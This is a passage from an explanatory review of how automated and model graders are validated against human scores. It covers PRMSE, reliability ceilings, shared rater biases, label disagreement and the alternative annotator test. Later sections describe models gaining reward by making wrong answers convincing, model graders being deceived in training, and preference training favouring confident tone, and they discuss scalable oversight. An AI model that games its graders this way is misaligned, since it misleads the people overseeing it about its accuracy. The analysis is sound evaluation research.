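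The usual limit on the difference in averages is stricter for subgroups, at 0.10 standard deviations. In a shared-rubric comparison, people and models are the subgroups that matter most, and even this limit is too loose. A scorer that rates human responses 0.09 standard deviations too low and model responses 0.09 too high is within the limit for both groups, but it shifts the gap between them by 0.18. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 1.8 points in the models' favour, enough to decide a close comparison. The limit should apply to the difference between the two errors.

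Casabianca and colleagues examine a newer measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Here $M$ is the automated score and $T$ is the average score the response would get from a very large number of human raters. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the scorer does no better than giving every response the average score. Human raters' random errors lower kappa but not PRMSE, though estimating PRMSE requires at least two human ratings for some responses.

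PRMSE falls when automated scores correlate imperfectly with $T$, are too high or low on average, or have the wrong spread. Suppose $T$ has a standard deviation of 10, and the automated scores correlate with it at 0.90. That correlation allows a PRMSE of at most 0.81. If the automated scores are 3 points too high on average, PRMSE drops by 0.09. If their standard deviation is also 6, when 9 would be best, PRMSE drops by another 0.09, to 0.63.

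Casabianca and colleagues report a test question on which the old measures looked excellent, with a kappa of 0.86 and an average difference of 0.01, but PRMSE was only 0.25. The kappa and PRMSE can't both describe the same scores on the same responses, since a kappa of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43. PRMSE was probably calculated from a smaller sample with two human ratings, so the example is weaker evidence against the old rules than it first appears. In 2023 there was no widely accepted minimum for PRMSE.

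The newer measure has mostly supplemented the older ones. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, still evaluates its scorer by exact agreement, weighted kappa and standardized differences. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, a 2026 study of French language certification, adds two checks. The first is whether accuracy holds up on a new set of essays, where the human raters did worse and the models slightly better. The second is calibration, or whether a scorer that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. The models beat individual human raters on every measure of accuracy. But on the essays that divided the raters, the models still relied on linguistic features, while people seemed to use other information as well.

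An organization should accept a scorer only for the prompt and type of work it tested that scorer on. Corsi and colleagues found that agreement between models and human markers was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. The organization should therefore check the scorer against human scores again when it uses a new model version or scores responses from a new source.

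## When are human scores a poor ground truth?

People use human scores and responses as a standard in three ways that rely on assumptions that can be wrong. Testing organizations accept an automated scorer if it agrees closely enough with human raters, which makes sense only if the human scores are about right. People who use an expert's response as a reference answer assume that it is ideal. People who use "human level" to mean the best score anyone could get assume that nothing can score higher than humans.

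### Random error limits agreement

A tired rater, or one who misreads a sentence, gives a score that is off by chance. Such errors limit how well any grader can agree with human ratings, as Uto showed in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026). Write a human score as $Y = T + e$, where $T$ is the average that a very large number of similar raters would give and $e$ is random error unrelated to $T$. The reliability is then $\rho = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_Y^2$. A perfect grader would report $T$ exactly, so its correlation with the human scores would be

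$$\frac{\text{Cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho}.$$

When human scores have a reliability of 0.60, a perfect grader's expected correlation with them is only about 0.77. The shortfall comes entirely from the raters, though a reader might blame the grader.

Many papers set the ceiling for a grader too low, at the agreement between two human raters. Suppose the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.60. One rater's reliability is then about 0.43, which is also the expected correlation between the two. A third rater would correlate with their average at √(0.43 × 0.60), or 0.51. A grader that reaches 0.55 therefore does better than a third rater would, but still falls well short of the 0.77 (√0.60) that a perfect grader could reach. The difference was larger in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking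 Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), where 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners. Their average was so reliable that a perfect grader could reach 0.99, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62.

Collecting more ratings per item raises the ceiling on a model's correlation with human scores. For judgments of how safe a street looks, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Noisy ratings don't explain every low correlation, though. The study's model reached 0.26, well below the ceiling of 0.74 for the ratings it actually had.

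Random error in human scores does less harm in training. A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average score for each kind of response, so with enough examples the raters' random errors cancel out. The model can therefore be more accurate than any of the raters.

### Errors that raters share

Confident wording can mislead many raters in the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models respond to requests in a confident or cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked the responses for errors, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed more false statements when the response sounded confident. Confidence also correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. In another part of the study, a refusal to answer lowered the overall rating far more than a factual error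 did.

The researchers used their own labels as the standard, and they concede that these aren't strictly unbiased. Good responses may also sound more confident because they are good. But if raters do reward confidence, a model trained on their ratings will learn to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues offered preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more confident than other models with similar quality ratings. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more generally that training on preferences rewards appearing knowledgeable and discourages admitting doubt.

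A shared bias can also lead people to choose the wrong grader. In the formula above, $T$ is the rating that raters would give on average, which includes any taste they share. Suppose $T$ correlates at 0.8 with real quality and the ratings again have a reliability of 0.60. A grader that measures quality perfectly will correlate with the ratings at 0.8 × 0.77, or 0.62. A grader that matches $T$ exactly, including the shared taste, will reach 0.77, so anyone who picks the grader that agrees more with the raters will pick the one that measures quality less well.

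Human scores can be highly reliable and still be a poor ground truth. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Depending on the criterion, one model grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. The experts' scores didn't predict the crowdworkers' scores any better than the model's did. Yet the crowdworkers agreed with one another enough that their average had a reliability of about 0.83.

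The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article a summary was about, but hardly at all on which system had written it. That makes their scores useless for comparing systems, however consistent they are. This flaw doesn't prove the experts right, and the two groups worked differently, since the experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones. Anyone who claims that a grader "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans gave the scores.

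### When more than one rating is defensible

Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that machine learning researchers usually treat differences between raters as noise, although many come from subjective judgments or from questions with several plausible answers. For example, raters may reasonably differ on whether a reply to a grieving customer is warm or intrusive.

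Asking raters to reconsider their own work can separate mistakes from defensible differences. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed these data with two definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the odds of error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. So people often departed from the consensus on these items but stood by their answers. The ninefold increase is partly a product of the method, because the researchers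 used the annotation patterns themselves to identify ambiguous items.

Most datasets can't separate raters' carelessness from legitimate differences of opinion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in physicians' yes/no judgments remained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. There is no way to tell how much of this, if any, came from either source, because no physician judged the same case twice and 94.1% of cases had only two raters.

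Human scores can mislead when a rater finds more than one answer reasonable but the rating form allows only one, a problem studied in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). Suppose 100 people say whether each of two comments is toxic. For the first comment, 50 think only "yes" is reasonable and 50 think only "no" is. For the second, all 100 find both answers reasonable, and half happen to pick "yes" and half "no". Both comments get a 50–50 split, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic has a much stronger case for removing the second.

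People and models also resolve such cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the single answers people gave, and Mistral Small came second to last. When the models were judged against all the answers people would find reasonable, Mistral Small was best at reproducing human filtering decisions, and Claude did 30% worse. The researchers had no human data on which answers people found reasonable and instead modelled those answers under a range of assumptions. The example therefore shows how far a ranking could change, but it can't establish which grader was better.

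Training towards the average rating is also a problem when raters disagree. If half of them want a two-line reply and half want a full explanation, a medium-length reply may get the best average score without satisfying either group.

### An expert's answer as the ideal

A reference answer can rule out other approaches, and it can also penalize a better response. Suppose the reference makes eight points, and a response makes six of them plus three equally valuable ones. The response makes nine useful points but scores 6 out of 8.

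Experts also make mistakes, as the error rates of the law professors and human peer reviewers show. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred model outputs to the professionally written or published reference texts, though confident wording also swayed those raters. A grader that gives full marks only for matching the reference cannot give a better response a higher score, and a model trained with that grader learns the expert's omissions along with the expert's skill. Meta's search for rubrics that score expert writing higher carries this risk too, because it treats a rubric as faulty for scoring a model-written section higher, even when that section is better.

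The reference answer is still a sound standard when correct responses vary little, as with a date or the result of a calculation. It is weakest for plans, arguments and designs.

### Work beyond the raters' ability

A grader can be more accurate than people even on simple tasks. In one set of small photographs with known labels, an average person is right 94% of the time. If a study treats that person's labels as the truth, a grader that is always right will appear to have a 6% error rate.

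Someone can check a judgment about a photograph by looking again, but errors are harder to catch when the raters can't judge the work. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how raters may mark down a correct response because they don't understand it, or reward a wrong one because it is convincing. The following invented example shows how the two failures can combine.

| | Model A | Model B |
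|---|---|---|
| Responses that are correct | 90% | 70% |
| Correct responses that raters accept | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong responses that raters accept | 20% | 60% |
| All responses that raters accept | 56% | 60% |

Model B wins although it is wrong three times as often. The problem is worse in training, where a model can gain more by making its wrong answers convincing than by being right more often. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters are convinced by 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives it a score of 48%. Being right 90% of the time would raise its score by 8 points, while making its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones would raise it by 12.

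Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. One partial solution is to give raters a critique written by another model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which raters with critiques caught more bugs in code than raters without them. But raters then have to judge whether the critique is right, which may be just as hard as judging the response.

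### The case for human scores

Human scores are still needed. For many criteria, the score is meant to measure people's reactions, so there is no separate correct answer for them to miss. If patients can't follow a leaflet, it is unclear, even if a model grader rates its prose highly.

Experts can also agree without an answer key, at least on specific points. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) had three professional editors mark faulty passages in news articles and short answers. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's. The editors agreed about as often as chance would predict on whether a whole text was "slop", with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. The overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks, but it is still a reason to ask experts where a response goes wrong rather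 than for an overall verdict.

The evidence against human ratings also comes mostly from other human judgments. People who checked carefully found that crowdworkers had missed errors in confident text. This supports giving raters more time and expertise, but it doesn't show that a model would do better.

Replacing people with model graders altogether would be circular. Models tend to have similar biases, so if the only test of a grader is whether other models agree with it, a shared preference for model-written text will be mistaken for accuracy. In the training experiments, researchers read the responses and discovered that the model graders had been deceived.

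### Alternatives to a single human score

The simplest alternative is to keep all the ratings. Reporting that 70% of raters found a reply respectful is more informative than reporting that the majority did. But estimating that percentage well takes many raters. If 70% of people would say yes, the majority of a five-person panel will still say no about 16% of the time. The distribution also includes careless answers, and someone who has to make one decision still needs a rule for turning the distribution into a yes or a no. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it.

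If there is one right answer but raters differ in skill, a latent-truth model can weight them. The best-known is by Dawid and Skene, from 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. For a yes/no criterion with ratings $x_j$, the odds that the right answer is yes are

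$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{no}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\prod_j \frac{P(x_j\mid \text{yes})}{P(x_j\mid \text{no})}.$$

Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A rater who is right 95% of the time says yes, and two who are right 65% of the time say no. The odds in favor of yes are (0.95/0.05) × (0.35/0.65)², or about 5.5 to 1, so the answer is probably yes despite the majority. This method assumes that raters err independently. If most raters are misled by confident wording, their shared mistake will be treated as the truth and the one careful rater will be rated unreliable. The method also assumes that there is a single correct answer. To check this, Chew and colleagues propose having raters judge one another's answers. If certain pairs consistently accept each other's answers and reject other people's, the raters probably hold different standards.

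Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can take a human rater's place. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 responses. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the others. Suppose the model does at least as well as Anna on 80% of responses, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 85%, with ties counting for both. Because the model is cheaper, the test allows it a margin, typically 20 percentage points against experts and 10 against crowdworkers. With a 20-point margin, the model beats Anna if 80% is significantly above 65% (85 minus 20). The model passes the test if it beats at least half the people, after a correction for making several comparisons.

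On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people rated different responses. The adapted test replaces one human rating of each response with the model's and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a small margin. Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed with the best of up to five prompting methods, though more attempts also mean more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasion.

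Both tests measure how closely a grader matches the human raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the scores are categories, the ideal grader on their measure always gives the majority's answer. A grader that catches an error most people missed therefore loses credit. Weak raters are also easier to beat, so a pass means little without evidence of the raters' expertise and agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, and note that no test based on human ratings can rule out a bias that people and models share.

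When the raters' scores are in doubt, experts can settle disagreements by pointing to evidence. This works best if they first score independently and then have to cite the passage, calculation or source that would change a colleague's mind. Otherwise they may defer to one another. Agreement among the SummEval experts rose from an alpha of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from better judgment rather than from seeing their colleagues' scores.

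Some rubric items can be checked factually, without relying on a rater's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a cited paper exists. But the tests may miss a bug, and a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Rubric writers may also be tempted to fill a rubric with whatever is easy to check.

Later outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a contract held up in court, come closest to what many users care about. But they take a long time to arrive and depend on much besides the response. If better advice raises recovery from 70% to 75%, a randomized study needs about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a response's quality, since a patient may recover despite bad advice. Outcomes are more useful for occasional checks of whether responses with higher rubric scores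 lead to better results.

One rubric may need several of these standards. For replies to patients about a new medicine, a reasonable choice would be:

| Criterion | Standard |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | Check against the official prescribing information |
| Mentions the main side effects, as judged by many raters of varying skill | Latent-truth model |
| Weighs the treatment options soundly | Specialists who cite evidence and resolve disagreements |
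| Is easy to understand | Patients' ratings, or a test of whether they can follow the advice |
| Has a suitable tone | The full distribution of patients' ratings |
| Helps patients keep taking the medicine | Later prescription records, compared across many patients |
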